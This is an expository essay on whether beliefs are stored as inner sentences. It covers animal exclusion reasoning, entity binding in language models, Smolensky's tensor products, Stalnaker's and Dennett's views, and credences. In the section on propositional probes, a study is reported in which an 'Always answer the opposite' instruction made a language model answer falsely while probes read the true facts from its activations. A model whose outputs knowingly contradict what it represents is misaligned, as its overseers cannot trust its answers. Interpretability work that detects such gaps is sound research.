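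It seems safe to assume that thought about sizes and positions is systematic. The inference from systematic thought to inner sentences is less secure, because sentences aren't the only representations with parts that can be rearranged. For example, swapping two markers on a map can reverse who is shown chasing whom.

### Six properties

Half a century after Fodor's book, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) defended the language of thought on different grounds in *The Best Game in Town*. They accept that maps can have recombinable parts and that minds use many formats, including images, so they look for six properties that together would mark a format as language-like.

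| Property | What it requires | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Separate parts stand for a thing and for each of its features | Deleting "square" from "that is a pink square object" leaves "pink" intact, but in a picture the same patch shows both |
| Role-filler independence | A role stays the same whatever fills it, and a filler stays the same in every role | "Dog" is the same symbol whether the dog chases or flees |
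| Predicate-argument structure | A predicate combines with an argument to make something true or false | "Tall" and "Mary" combine into Tall(Mary) |
| Logical operators | There are separate symbols for "not", "and", "or" or "if" | ¬ is the same symbol in ¬L and ¬R |
| Inferential promiscuity | Many inferences can use the representation automatically, without help from a spoken language | Learning that a cup is empty changes where an animal looks next |
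| Abstract content | A symbol can stand for a category without sensory detail | A symbol stands for bottles, but for no particular shape or colour of bottle |

The third property requires the representation itself to be divided into predicate and argument. A single unstructured unit in a network could represent that John smokes, but it would lack this division, so Quilty-Dunn and colleagues are defending the structure reading.

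They don't treat any of the six properties as strictly necessary, and they allow that other formats have some of them. They argue that the properties keep turning up together, which would be odd unless a single format were responsible. Much of their evidence concerns object files, the temporary records that people use to keep track of the things they see. People remembering several objects can forget the colour of one but remember its orientation. They also sometimes attach a feature, such as colour, to the wrong object, so the feature must have its own representation. These effects persist when people's speech is occupied with another task, so silent description is unlikely to explain them. Object files also record categories. Someone who has just seen a picture of an apple on an object responds faster when the word "apple" appears on that object.

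Bumblebees provide a simpler case of abstract content. In a 2020 experiment, they recognised by sight objects that they had touched in the dark but never seen. Touch and sight must have contributed to a common record of shape, though that record need not have been a formula.

The argument relies on a cluster of six properties, so it is unclear whether a creature with three of them counts for the theory or against it. Having sentence-like structure then starts to look like a matter of degree. Evidence of logical operators would help the theory most, because pictures have no obvious way to express "or" and "not".

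### Reasoning by exclusion

The example of the animal with two cups comes from a real experiment. In a task that the psychologist Josep Call introduced in 2004, an animal sees an experimenter hide food in one of two cups and then sees that one of them is empty. Some members of almost every species tested go to the other cup, and so do 17-month-old children. One possible explanation is that they reason from L ∨ R and ¬R to L.

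Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey proposed a simpler explanation in 2016. The animal may begin with two unconnected thoughts, "maybe left" and "maybe right". When it sees that the right cup is empty, it would delete "maybe right" and choose the left cup because only "maybe left" remains. It would not need the concept "or", and it would be no surer about the left cup than before.

*Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot?* (Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues, 2018) reviews older experiments that fit this explanation rather well. In one, a man walked behind three barriers with a toy and came out empty-handed. A searcher who reasons by exclusion should hurry to the third barrier after finding nothing behind the first two. Five-year-old children did speed up, but dogs slowed down, as if losing interest. In another, chimpanzees could look into three tubes before choosing the one with the treat. After finding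 two tubes empty, they chose the third without looking on 13.9% of trials. This is weak evidence of deduction, because they chose without looking almost as often, on 12.5% of trials, after finding only one tube empty, when they couldn't have deduced the answer.

Mody and Carey designed a task with four cups to distinguish the two explanations. The experimenter hides one reward in cup A or cup B and another in cup C or cup D, then shows that B is empty. Someone who started with "A or B" now knows that A has a reward, while C and D each have an even chance. Someone who started with only "maybe A", "maybe B", "maybe C" and "maybe D" has three possibilities left and no reason to prefer A. Children aged two and a half chose A 36% of the time, no better than guessing among three cups. Children aged three to five did better than chance.

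Pepperberg and colleagues gave the task to Griffin, a 20-year-old Grey parrot who had learned English words for objects, colours and shapes but none for "and", "or", "not" or "if". He chose the right cup on nearly every trial and outperformed five-year-olds. Control trials ruled out that he had simply learned to pick the cup next to the empty one. He also passed a three-cup version, in which one reward is under a cup standing alone and the other is under one of a pair. In an article published by Lafeber, a bird-food company, his laboratory reports that three more parrots passed both tasks in 2025, doing at least as well as five-year-olds. Baboons have had more moderate success with four cups.

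These results are evidence against the view that an animal must learn the word "or" before it can solve such problems. They don't show that Griffin has an inner symbol for "or". His laboratory wrote in another article for Lafeber that the data are consistent with a full grasp of "or" and "not" but cannot prove it.

One alternative is that the parrot imagines whole scenes. There are four ways to place the rewards: A and C, A and D, B and C, or B and D. Suppose the parrot gives each a credence of 0.25. When it sees that B is empty, it discards the last two scenes, and its credence in each of the first two rises to 0.5. A has a reward in both remaining scenes, so the parrot's credence that A has a reward is 1. C and D each have a reward in only one, so its credence for each is 0.5. This is the conditionalization described earlier, and the parrot could do it with four mental pictures and no formulas.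 Pepperberg and colleagues acknowledge a possibility of this sort. Failing the task is therefore more informative than passing it, because failure suggests that the same creature solved the two-cup task without "or".

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues describe a 2018 study that tried to find out how 12-month-old infants reach a conclusion, as well as whether they reach it. The infants saw two objects, such as a snake and a ball, go behind a screen. One of the two then went into a cup, but the infants couldn't see which. When the snake appeared from behind the screen, they had enough information to work out that the ball was in the cup, and they looked for longer if the cup turned out to hold something else. At the moment of inference, the infants' pupils widened and their eyes darted to the object that was still hidden, as adults' did in the same task.

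The shared pattern suggests that infants and adults solve the task in the same way, but that way might not involve formulas. Adults can reason with "or", but they can also picture the ball in the cup, and widening pupils may reflect the effort of either. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues consider this possibility but still prefer the logical explanation, partly because they think they have independent evidence that object files are language-like. Carey, whose experiments they rely on, is more sceptical. Another difficulty for their view is that children of two and a half fail with four cups. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues suggest that tracking four cups and two hidden rewards overloads a small child's memory. That could well be right, as Griffin's visual memory is about as good as a human adult's.

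### Networks whose beliefs don't come apart

Researchers can inspect every number in an artificial network, though nobody can yet read the format of a parrot's thoughts from its brain. In 1989 the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that a search for separate beliefs would fail in some networks.

One argument starts from how people ordinarily explain actions. Someone may believe both that the shop shuts at six and that it is going to rain. Either belief could make them hurry, but it makes sense to say that they hurried because of the shop, not the rain. This requires the two beliefs to be separate states, each of which can affect behaviour without the other. Fodor's inner formulas would easily meet that requirement.

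Ramsey, Stich and Garon then trained a small network to judge whether sixteen sentences, such as "dogs have fur", were true. Its knowledge lay in the strengths of the connections between its units, and the same connections contributed to every answer. They found no part that stored only the fact that dogs have fur. When they trained another network on the same sentences plus one more, the connection strengths differed throughout. It therefore made little sense to ask which stored fact had produced a particular answer. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs in the ordinary sense. A defender of Fodor can reply that people plainly do have beliefs, so human memory can't work like this.

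The argument mainly concerns storage. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes beliefs that someone has even while asleep from judgements that are active at a given moment. In a network, the beliefs would be in the connection strengths and the judgements in the activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. A network might mix all its stored facts together and still produce separate states when it uses them.

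Chalmers also explains why an observer has to find out how a system's concepts fit together, and not just which ones are active. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

### Who lives in Italy

Suppose a language model is given the text "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru." To answer questions about it, the model must represent which person lives in which country. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a way to read formulas such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy) from the model's activations, without asking the model anything.

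They first trained simple probes to recognise concepts. One probe takes the activation at a single word and returns a name, or nothing if there is no name there. Others do the same for countries, occupations and foods. The probes return Greg, Laura, Italy and Peru, but not which person goes with which country.

For the pairings they relied on earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt (2024), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, who had found that an activation carries a kind of tag in addition to its concept. Roughly,

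activation at "Greg" = Greg + name tag 1

activation at "Italy" = Italy + country tag 1

and the words in the other sentence carry tags numbered 2. To read the formulas, one matches each country with the name whose tag goes with it. Since Italy is a country, the relation must be LivesIn.

The tags were hard to find among the 5,120 numbers that make up each activation. Feng and colleagues first erased the difference between tags 1 and 2 by moving both to their midpoint, after which the model did no better than chance at choosing between the two countries. Then they worked out which pairs of small changes, one to a name's activation and one to a country's, would restore the right answer. Fifty directions in the space of activations were enough. As a check, they took passages about three people and exchanged only this part of the activations between two of the people. The model then answered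 as if the two had swapped countries. Exchanging a random set of directions didn't have this effect.

Each test passage contained six facts about two people. The method recovered all six facts for 97% of passages made from simple templates, 55% of passages that another model had rewritten as short stories, and 26% of passages that the other model had also translated into Spanish, although most of the individual facts were still correct. Feng and colleagues also put the sentence "Always answer the opposite" in front of the template passages. The model's answers were completely right only 7% of the time, but the formulas read from its activations were right 98% of the time. A person playing a game of opposites would presumably also still believe the truth.

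This is good evidence that one network represents some facts with recurring, separable parts. Feng and colleagues can change the pairing without changing the concepts, much as one can change a formula by moving a name. But their method doesn't detect the relation that appears in the formulas. It infers "lives in" from the fact that Italy is a country, so it couldn't distinguish living in Italy from having been born there. Its measure of how well two activations go together is also symmetric, so it could pair "dog" with "cat" but not determine which was chasing the other. Feng and colleagues leave the binding of things to roles for future work, and they didn't look for "not" or "or".

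They also leave out facts that change over time, which seem harder to find. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined passages in which people move objects among seven boxes. Probes of the activations of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, found no consistent record of what all the boxes contained. A model may be able to work out what is in a box when asked, without keeping an up-to-date list of formulas like the belief sets that logicians study.

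### The same test without words

A language model learns from sentences, so it would be unsurprising if it picked up some of their structure. A similar result in a model trained without words, such as a network trained only to predict the next frames of a video, would support Fodor's view more strongly.

Suppose such a network watches a red ball roll behind one screen and a blue cube slide behind another. Researchers would look for parts of the activations that stand for red, blue, ball and cube, and for something like a tag that joins red to ball. Then they would swap the tags on the colours and change nothing else. If the network now predicted that a blue ball would come out, they would have the equivalent of Feng and colleagues' swap.

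Researchers could test for roles with a film of a dog chasing a cat. If the network represents roles, swapping whatever marks the chaser and the chased should make it predict that the dog will flee, and the same swap should work for a fox and a hen. Researchers would also need to check that the tag is more than a location. Because things in a picture are in different places, a network could keep "red" with "ball" by recording both at the same place, which would be closer to a map than to a sentence. A similar doubt applies to the text model, since Feng and colleagues found that their fifty directions partly reflect word order.

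Quilty-Dunn and colleagues thought the image networks of a few years ago had little structure of this kind. In a 2020 study, several networks trained to tell circles from squares classified a circle with a jagged outline as a square, because they relied on small stretches of the edge and ignored the overall shape. This evidence concerns particular networks and how they were trained. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues make no claim about what networks can do in principle, and they thought newer designs might do better.

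### Systematic behaviour without formulas

Even a wordless network that could handle every reversal might not contain formulas. *Systematicity redux* summarises Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge to connectionists as a dilemma. Connectionist networks are inadequate as theories of the mind if they can't explain systematic thought, but they offer no alternative to Fodor's theory if they explain it by building a language of thought out of simple units. To meet the challenge, connectionists need a network that is systematic without implementing a language of thought.

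In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a way to represent who does what as a list of numbers, using tensor products. In a small example with made-up numbers, dog is (2, 1), cat is (1, 2), the role of chaser is (1, 1) and the role of chased is (1, −1). Multiplying each of an animal's numbers by each of a role's numbers puts the animal in that role. The dog as chaser becomes (2, 2, 1, 1), and the cat as chased becomes (1, −1, 2, −2). Adding the two lists gives (3, 1, 3, −1), which represents the whole thought that the dog is chasing the cat.

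| Thought | What the network holds |
|---|---|
| The dog chases the cat | 3, 1, 3, −1 |
| The cat chases the dog | 3, −1, 3, 1 |

None of the four numbers represents the dog alone, but the network can recover the chaser by adding each pair of numbers and halving the result. This gives (2, 1), the dog, for the first thought and (1, 2), the cat, for the second. Subtracting instead of adding recovers the animal being chased. A network that can represent one of these thoughts in this way can represent the other, because the same arithmetic produces both.

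Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object that such schemes only simulate a language of thought, since the original elements don't survive in the combination. That is true of the example, so the structure reading would be false of this network, at least if it requires a belief to contain its parts as a written formula does. But the same fact also undermines the claim that only inner sentences could explain systematic thought.

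Fodor and Pylyshyn would answer that nothing about networks forces them to work like this. Another network could represent the dog chasing the cat but not the cat chasing the dog, so systematicity would be an accident of design or training. But the same is true of machines that use formulas. A programmer could easily build one that accepts Chases(dog, cat) and rejects Chases(cat, dog). Something else must explain why either kind of machine is systematic, and having learned in a world where chases go in both directions might be enough.

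The language model that Feng and colleagues studied seems closer to Fodor's picture than Smolensky's network is, because "Greg" remains a separate component whichever tag accompanies it. An observer who only wants to say what each system represents can ignore this difference. Chases(dog, cat) is the right formula for the list 3, 1, 3, −1, even though no part of the list means "dog".

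## The view that sentences only describe a belief

Anyone who writes Chases(dog, cat) for a list of four numbers is using the formula only as a description. Some philosophers think this is how we use sentences whenever we ascribe beliefs, whether to networks, animals or each other. On their view, a believer is ready to act as though the world were a certain way, and the content of the belief is the set of possible situations in which the world is that way.

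### Belief as readiness to act

Frank Ramsey sketched part of this view in *Facts and Propositions* (1927), using the example of a chicken. We can say that the chicken believes a certain kind of caterpillar to be poisonous, and mean only that it has stopped eating such caterpillars after some unpleasant experiences. Ramsey suggested that what the chicken believes depends on when its behaviour is useful. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful only if they are poisonous, so the chicken's belief is that they are poisonous. He then turned to his main subject, beliefs that people express in words. The American philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis later built general theories of belief on similar lines.

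Stalnaker (1984) called his approach "pragmatic" as opposed to "linguistic". His definition, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), covers belief and desire together. Someone believes P if they are inclined to do what would usually get them what they want if P and their other beliefs were true. They desire P if they are inclined to do what would usually bring P about if their beliefs were true. Each definition refers to the other because a belief alone doesn't lead to any particular behaviour. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who believe it will rain take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry and think the umbrella will help.

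Stalnaker (1990), in *Mental Content and Linguistic Form*, also explains how a state comes to be about something. A state carries the information that P if P caused it and the system would not have been in that state otherwise. It represents P if it would carry that information under normal conditions, so it can be mistaken under abnormal ones. The state is a belief only if the information is also available to guide what the system does.

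Stalnaker's example is a man named Angus, who believes that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London. When Angus wants a short journey and doesn't care which of the two cities he visits, he goes to Liverpool, and he answers correctly when asked about the distances. Suppose he keeps this information in a mental map and consults it whenever he plans a trip. It would be odd to conclude that he doesn't have the belief. Stalnaker allows that psychologists may one day find sentences in the head, but he thinks we make no claim about this when we ordinarily say what someone believes. If we did, we would be guessing about the brain whenever we said where somebody thinks Liverpool is.

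A set of situations can describe Angus's belief however he stores the information, because the set includes every arrangement of Britain in which Edinburgh is nearer to Liverpool. Some beliefs need an extra detail, since an animal may know exactly where the food is in a maze without knowing its own location there. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that Lewis and Stalnaker therefore agreed that we must mark the believer's own place in each situation.

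The American philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a similar view by asking how we predict behaviour. We treat a person or an animal as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its circumstances, and expect it to do whatever would satisfy those wants. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) claims that anything whose behaviour this method reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Dennett (1995) applied the idea to raccoons: "You might as well call the state of the raccoon a belief" (quoted in Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021, *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*). He argued that we could call the state a "registration" or a data structure, but we would still use the ordinary logic of belief to work out what the raccoon will do next.

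Dennett thinks people mistake beliefs for stored sentences because of language. A customer who orders baked beans has no particular number in mind and would be surprised if the waiter asked how many. Dennett thinks putting a belief into words often requires this kind of precision, which people add without noticing. If he is right, some of the noise in the mapping comes from sentences that are more precise than the beliefs they describe.

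Several philosophers, including Davidson, have compared belief sentences to the numbers on a temperature scale. Some relations between the numbers match relations between states of the air, and others belong only to the scale. The number 20 is twice 10, but a day at 20°C isn't twice as warm as a day at 10°C, since the same days measure 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. But the steps from 10°C to 20°C and from 20°C to 30°C are equal, and they remain equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. Similarly, the fact that L ∧ R entails L matters to what an animal will do, but the fact that L ∧ R contains the letter L may belong only to the notation. Robert Matthews defended this comparison at length in *The Measure of Mind* (2007).

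### Credences from choices

We can trust a temperature scale because we know which features of the numbers correspond to features of the air. Decision theorists have proved comparable results for belief, called representation theorems. These start from an agent's preferences, meaning which options it would choose over which. If the preferences obey certain axioms, then there are credences and utilities that fit them, where a utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. Fitting means that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences. One axiom requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Another requires it to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them.

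Ramsey described a way to measure belief in 1926, and a version of his method would work on an animal that never speaks, for example one that prefers grapes to raisins and raisins to nothing.

1. Find a lamp that turns red or blue, such that the animal doesn't mind whether it gets a grape on red and nothing on blue or the other way round. If it doesn't care about the colours themselves, its credence in red is 0.5.
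2. Set the utility of a grape at 1 and of nothing at 0. If the animal is indifferent between a raisin and a grape on red, the utility of a raisin is 0.5.
3. Offer the animal either a raisin or whatever is under the left cup, which is a grape if it is anything. If the animal is indifferent, its credence in L is 0.5. If it goes for the cup, its credence is higher.

Other foods would narrow the credence further. The theorem assumes far more preferences than any animal will display, including preferences between gambles that nobody could offer it. Real choices also break the axioms, so the exact numbers are again an idealisation.

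The theorem also shows only that the agent chooses *as if* it had these credences. That is enough for someone who thinks belief is a disposition to choose, but not for someone who wants to know what is going on inside the agent. Chalmers classes the method as behavioural for this reason. Lewis allowed more evidence. In a problem he set in 1974, an interpreter knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including those about his brain, and must work out what Karl believes, wants and means.

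The two best-known theorems attach credences to different things. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage distinguished states of the world from outcomes and treated an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to each state. His theory attaches credences to sets of states and utilities to outcomes. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) attaches both credences and utilities to the propositions of a single algebra, which includes propositions about the agent's own acts. The agent ranks these propositions by how much it would welcome the news that each was true.

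Savage's axioms determine the credences completely, assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. They determine the utilities except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale. Jeffrey's theory usually leaves the credences partly open, as this example with made-up numbers shows.

| Situation | Credence (version 1) | Utility (version 1) | Credence (version 2) | Utility (version 2) |
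|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

For Jeffrey, the utility of "good or middling" is the average of the two utilities, weighted by credence. This is 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.33 in version 1 and 0.25 ÷ 0.875 = 0.29 in version 2, but both versions rank all the propositions built from these situations in the same order. Compared with an agent that fits version 1, an agent that fits version 2 is half as confident of the bad situation and dislikes it twice as much, yet the two have the same preferences. This slack disappears only if utilities have no upper or lower limit. That condition doesn't settle whether the choice of formulas also leaves slack.

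### The tiger behind the door

Robotics researchers use credences to plan for machines that can't observe everything they need to know. In a standard example, which Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra used in a 1998 paper, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen first, and when it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. It loses 1 point for listening, gains 10 for finding the reward and loses 100 for meeting the tiger.

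The agent begins with a credence of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. Suppose that it listens and hears the tiger on the left. Conditionalization gives

0.5 × 0.85 ÷ (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85.

If it listens again and hears the tiger on the left again, its credence becomes

0.85 × 0.85 ÷ (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 ÷ 0.745 ≈ 0.97.

If the next sound had come from the right, the credence would have gone back to 0.5.

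These numbers affect what the agent should do. If its credence that the tiger is on the left is p, opening the right-hand door earns 10p − 100(1 − p) points on average. That average is −45 at the start, −6.5 after one sound and about +6.7 after two. Suppose an observer knows the payoffs and sees the agent open the right-hand door when it was free to walk away. The observer could infer that the agent's credence is at least about 0.91, because below that the agent should expect to lose points.

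The two possible situations form four sets, so this algebra has four propositions. We can write them all with a single atom, T, which stands for "the tiger is behind the left door".

| The tiger is | Formula | Credence at first | After one sound | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| behind the left door and not behind it | T ∧ ¬T | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| behind the left door | T | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| behind the right door | ¬T | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
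| behind one door or the other | T ∨ ¬T | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent may store only the number 0.97. No part of that number means "tiger" or "not". The agent needs no separate record for ¬T, because its credence in ¬T is 1 − 0.97 = 0.03. The formulas describe this agent correctly even though the structure reading is false of it.

### A formula for every proposition

Formulas were available for the tiger because we can present every algebra of propositions as the formulas of some propositional theory. A propositional theory consists of a set of atoms and some formulas that serve as axioms. Two formulas express the same proposition in the theory if the axioms prove them equivalent.

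For example, an engineer might have started with two atoms, L for "the tiger is on the left" and R for "the tiger is on the right". Without axioms, these give sixteen propositions, as in the cups example. But there is exactly one tiger, so the engineer adds the axioms L ∨ R and ¬(L ∧ R). Now R is equivalent to ¬L, L ∨ R is equivalent to any logical truth, and only four distinct propositions remain.

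A general recipe works for any algebra:

1. Give each proposition an atom of its own as a label.
2. Add axioms that copy the structure of the algebra. If proposition b is the negation of proposition a, add an axiom saying that the atom for b is true exactly when the atom for a is false. Do the same for every "and" and every "or".
3. These axioms make every formula, however long, equivalent to a single atom, because we can replace its parts with atoms one at a time, starting from the innermost.
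4. The axioms never make two different propositions equivalent. They all hold when we read each atom as the proposition it labels, and on that reading different atoms still stand for different propositions.

The formulas therefore match the algebra exactly. The method uses more atoms than necessary, four for the tiger where one would do, and a large algebra may need infinitely many. But it always works, whether the system holds its information in a map, a picture, a vector or some other format. If the contents are sets of situations, an observer can always form an algebra from them, even if the system has no way of representing "not", because any set has a complement and any two sets have an overlap and a union.

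The recipe guarantees only formulas. Its atoms are just labels, and English may have no phrase for what an atom labels, such as the way a raccoon tells dustbins apart by smell.

### The thermostat

If a formal description always exists, the description reading may be too easy to satisfy. A thermostat, for example, distinguishes a room that is too cold from one that isn't. If C stands for "the room is too cold", the four propositions are C ∧ ¬C, C, ¬C and C ∨ ¬C, which form the same algebra as the tiger's. Nothing in the algebra connects C with a room. Dennett points out that the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. We also can't tell from the algebra whether the thermostat believes anything.

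Dennett considers an even less promising candidate, the lectern in his lecture room. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it won't move. Dennett rejects the example because anyone ascribing these beliefs already knows what the lectern will do and chooses them to fit. He does count the thermostat as a minimal case of belief. Suppose that engineers give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the machine could do without internal changes. Eventually, practically the only sensible interpretation of its states is that they are about the heat in that particular room.

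This explains how a state gets a definite content, but it does less to explain when we should speak of belief at all. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes that ascribing beliefs and desires is legitimate only if it unifies behaviour that would otherwise have nothing in common. A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. If one rule linking the chemical to the movement covers everything it does, we gain nothing by adding that it thinks there is food about. Another animal might seek food in many ways and in response to many cues. If its actions share only that each would probably get it food in surroundings like the animal's, we need the idea of getting food to describe the pattern.

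The thermostat fails Bennett's test, but so does the tiger agent, at least as described. Its credence depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other. A counter could add one for each sound on the left and subtract one for each sound on the right, and the agent could open the right-hand door when the count reached two. The credences describe this agent correctly, but we can predict what it will do without them. A raccoon would do better if it tipped a dustbin over one night, prised the lid off the next, and dug under a new fence to reach it on the third. These movements have little in common except that each makes sense for an animal that believes there is food in the bin.

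Bennett accepts that his condition makes belief a matter of degree. Without a condition like this, belief may be very widespread. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that on Stalnaker's definition even a simple program that learns by trial and error from rewards could have beliefs, if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goals. Bennett's condition seems a reasonable addition to the description reading. We can use the algebra to work out what a system would believe if it believed anything, and the variety of behaviour that those beliefs explain gives us a reason to think it has them.

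### A silent player hunting for keys

People readily ascribe detailed beliefs to agents that never speak. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Lance Ying, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues studied how people do this. Participants watched an animated player move through a maze towards one of four gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and some of the keys were in closed boxes. Forty-two people wrote English sentences describing the player's beliefs, at the start and end of the animation, about what was in the boxes. About 200 others then rated how likely some of these sentences were to be true.

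To rate the same sentences, the researchers' computer model first used a language model to translate each one into a formula about the player's credences. "Believes" became a credence of at least 0.75, "might" at least 0.2 and "must" at least 0.95. Another part of the model computed how well many combinations of goals and starting credences would explain the player's route, and scored the formula accordingly.

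In one maze the player begins by walking away from box 3. People and the model both rated "The player believes that box 3 is empty" as more likely than not. When the player then finds box 2 empty and turns back towards box 3, both sets of ratings fell. Ratings fell more slowly for the claim that the player had *initially* believed box 3 was empty, since the player might only have thought box 2 was a better choice.

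Over twenty mazes, the model's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation fell to 0.10 in a version of the model in which the player already knew where every key was, so people can't simply have been reporting where the keys were. It was 0.40 in a version in which the player couldn't plan. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that handles both images and text, reached 0.52 at best.

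Ying and colleagues chose the thresholds to fit the ratings, which makes the agreement look somewhat better. A more basic limit is that the player was an animated figure whose behaviour the researchers had designed to suggest particular beliefs. The experiment is good evidence that people ascribe beliefs to silent agents roughly as Stalnaker and Dennett describe, by asking what would make the behaviour sensible, but it can't show that an agent has those beliefs.

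*Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, a later study by the same group, tested which of several plausible beliefs people prefer to mention. For each of 18 scenes, 41 participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs. The probability that a statement was true did not predict the rankings very well (a correlation of 0.36), but a measure of whether the belief would have caused the player's actions predicted them much better (0.81). When the player walks to box 1, for instance, it is more natural to say "The player thinks that there is a blue key in box 1" than "The player believes that box 2 is empty", even if the player has just looked in box 2. People seem to apply something like Bennett's standard without instruction, and pick the formulas that explain what the agent is doing.

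### Seventeen is prime

The main problem with treating content as a set of situations is that beliefs true in exactly the same situations become the same belief, as with L and ¬¬L. "Seventeen is prime" and "the angles of a Euclidean triangle add up to 180 degrees" are both true in every possible situation, so anyone who believes one would also believe the other, along with every other mathematical truth. AGM and Bayesian theorists can call their logically omniscient agent an idealisation, but this is harder for Stalnaker, because on his view the omniscience follows from what content is.

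Stalnaker replies that people in such cases always lack some information, often about words or symbols. Suppose that O'Leary accepts one sentence and rejects another with the same content. He can't know that they have the same content, so he must be ignorant of the content of at least one of them. A sentence's content is a contingent fact, since its words could have meant something else. O'Leary therefore leaves open some possible situations that a better-informed person rules out, and a set of situations can represent that difference.

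This is convincing for "All woodchucks are groundhogs", if O'Leary hasn't learned that the two words name the same animal. It also works fairly well for "Hesperus is Phosphorus", which joins two old names for Venus. In a later essay, *Assertion Revisited*, Stalnaker describes a possibility O'Leary might be leaving open, in which one heavenly body is visible in the evening and another in the morning, each with one of the names. O'Leary's ignorance is then partly about words and partly about astronomy.

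Mathematics is harder for this view, because someone who thinks about prime numbers doesn't seem to be thinking about symbols. Stalnaker's best example is a community that counts in base eight, where "ten" means eight and "one hundred" means sixty-four. A child there believes what it would express by saying "twenty-six times one hundred equals twenty-six hundred". In our terms, this says that 22 times 64 is 1,408, which most of us would have to work out, and it would be misleading to describe the child's belief that way. The belief seems to be partly about how the child's numerals behave. But the ancient Greeks, who used none of our notation, believed as we do that the square root of two is irrational. Stalnaker suggests that they and we have parallel beliefs about different symbols with a similar structure. This looks strained, since mathematicians with very different notations would then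 agree about less than they appear to.

A machine can handle one notation better than an equivalent one. Ying and colleagues had a language model translate their English sentences into two formal languages that could express the same claims. One had symbols for "believes" and "might", while the other had only comparisons of probabilities. With the same method, the model translated 91% of the sentences correctly into the first language and 42% into the second. Stalnaker could say that the machine is handling the same content differently in the two languages, and that seems right here.

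Stalnaker's reply about symbols is less useful for systems without words. He imagines solitary Martians who calculate and experiment but never communicate. One of them might have worked out that seventeen is prime without yet having proved the theorem about triangles, so the difference between the two beliefs can't depend on what a thinker would say aloud. The Martian could at least be ignorant of how its own inner symbols relate to each other, but a rat, if it has inner symbols at all, presumably has no opinions about them.

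Rats don't raise the problem with pairs like L and ¬¬L, because nothing a rat does could favour one formula over the other. Wordless systems raise a difficulty when they fail to work out what follows from information they already have. A chess program has the whole position, which together with the rules settles whether White can force a win. "White can force a win" is therefore true in every situation with that position or in none, so the program's credence should be 1 or 0. Yet a program may give White's chances as 0.6. Even if we interpret that number as a credence about who will actually win, which depends on how the players play, the program may raise it after searching further ahead, when it has learned nothing new about the position or the players.

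Lewis dealt with imperfect reasoners in another way. He wrote in 1982 that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No possible situation fits all three beliefs. Lewis concluded that his beliefs had been split into fragments, and that different ones had guided him on different occasions. We could describe a rat the same way if it has learned two routes but never combined them, using one set of situations for each route. This solution doesn't require words, and it suits a theory that defines beliefs by how they guide action. But the observer can no longer use a single set of credences on a single algebra, and has to infer the number of fragments from the rat's behaviour.

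### Attitudes that needn't resemble sentences

Chalmers proposes the term "generalized propositional attitudes" for attitudes that may differ from familiar belief or desire and whose content need not have the structure of a sentence. His examples include a mouse with a map-like representation of places and a bee that senses its surroundings. Their inner states represent the world as being some way, correctly or incorrectly. We can specify this content as a set of possible situations, or perhaps as a spatial structure.

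The term also lets researchers avoid some disputes about minds. Many people who would hesitate to say that an AI system believes anything will accept that it has a model of its surroundings. Chalmers is willing to ascribe such attitudes even to a thermostat, which plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. He admits that defining the conditions for these attitudes precisely will take work.

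The thermostat counts as having a generalized propositional attitude, so such an attitude can be much less than a belief. To credit the mouse with beliefs, a theorist still has to show that its map guides a wide enough range of behaviour, such as taking a new route when the usual one is blocked. The choice between Chalmers's two ways of specifying content also matters more for the mouse than for the thermostat. A set of situations records which arrangements of the maze the mouse has ruled out, while a spatial structure keeps the distances and directions in a single layout, which is closer to what the mouse would use to find a detour.

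## The view that maps and images hold knowledge in another form

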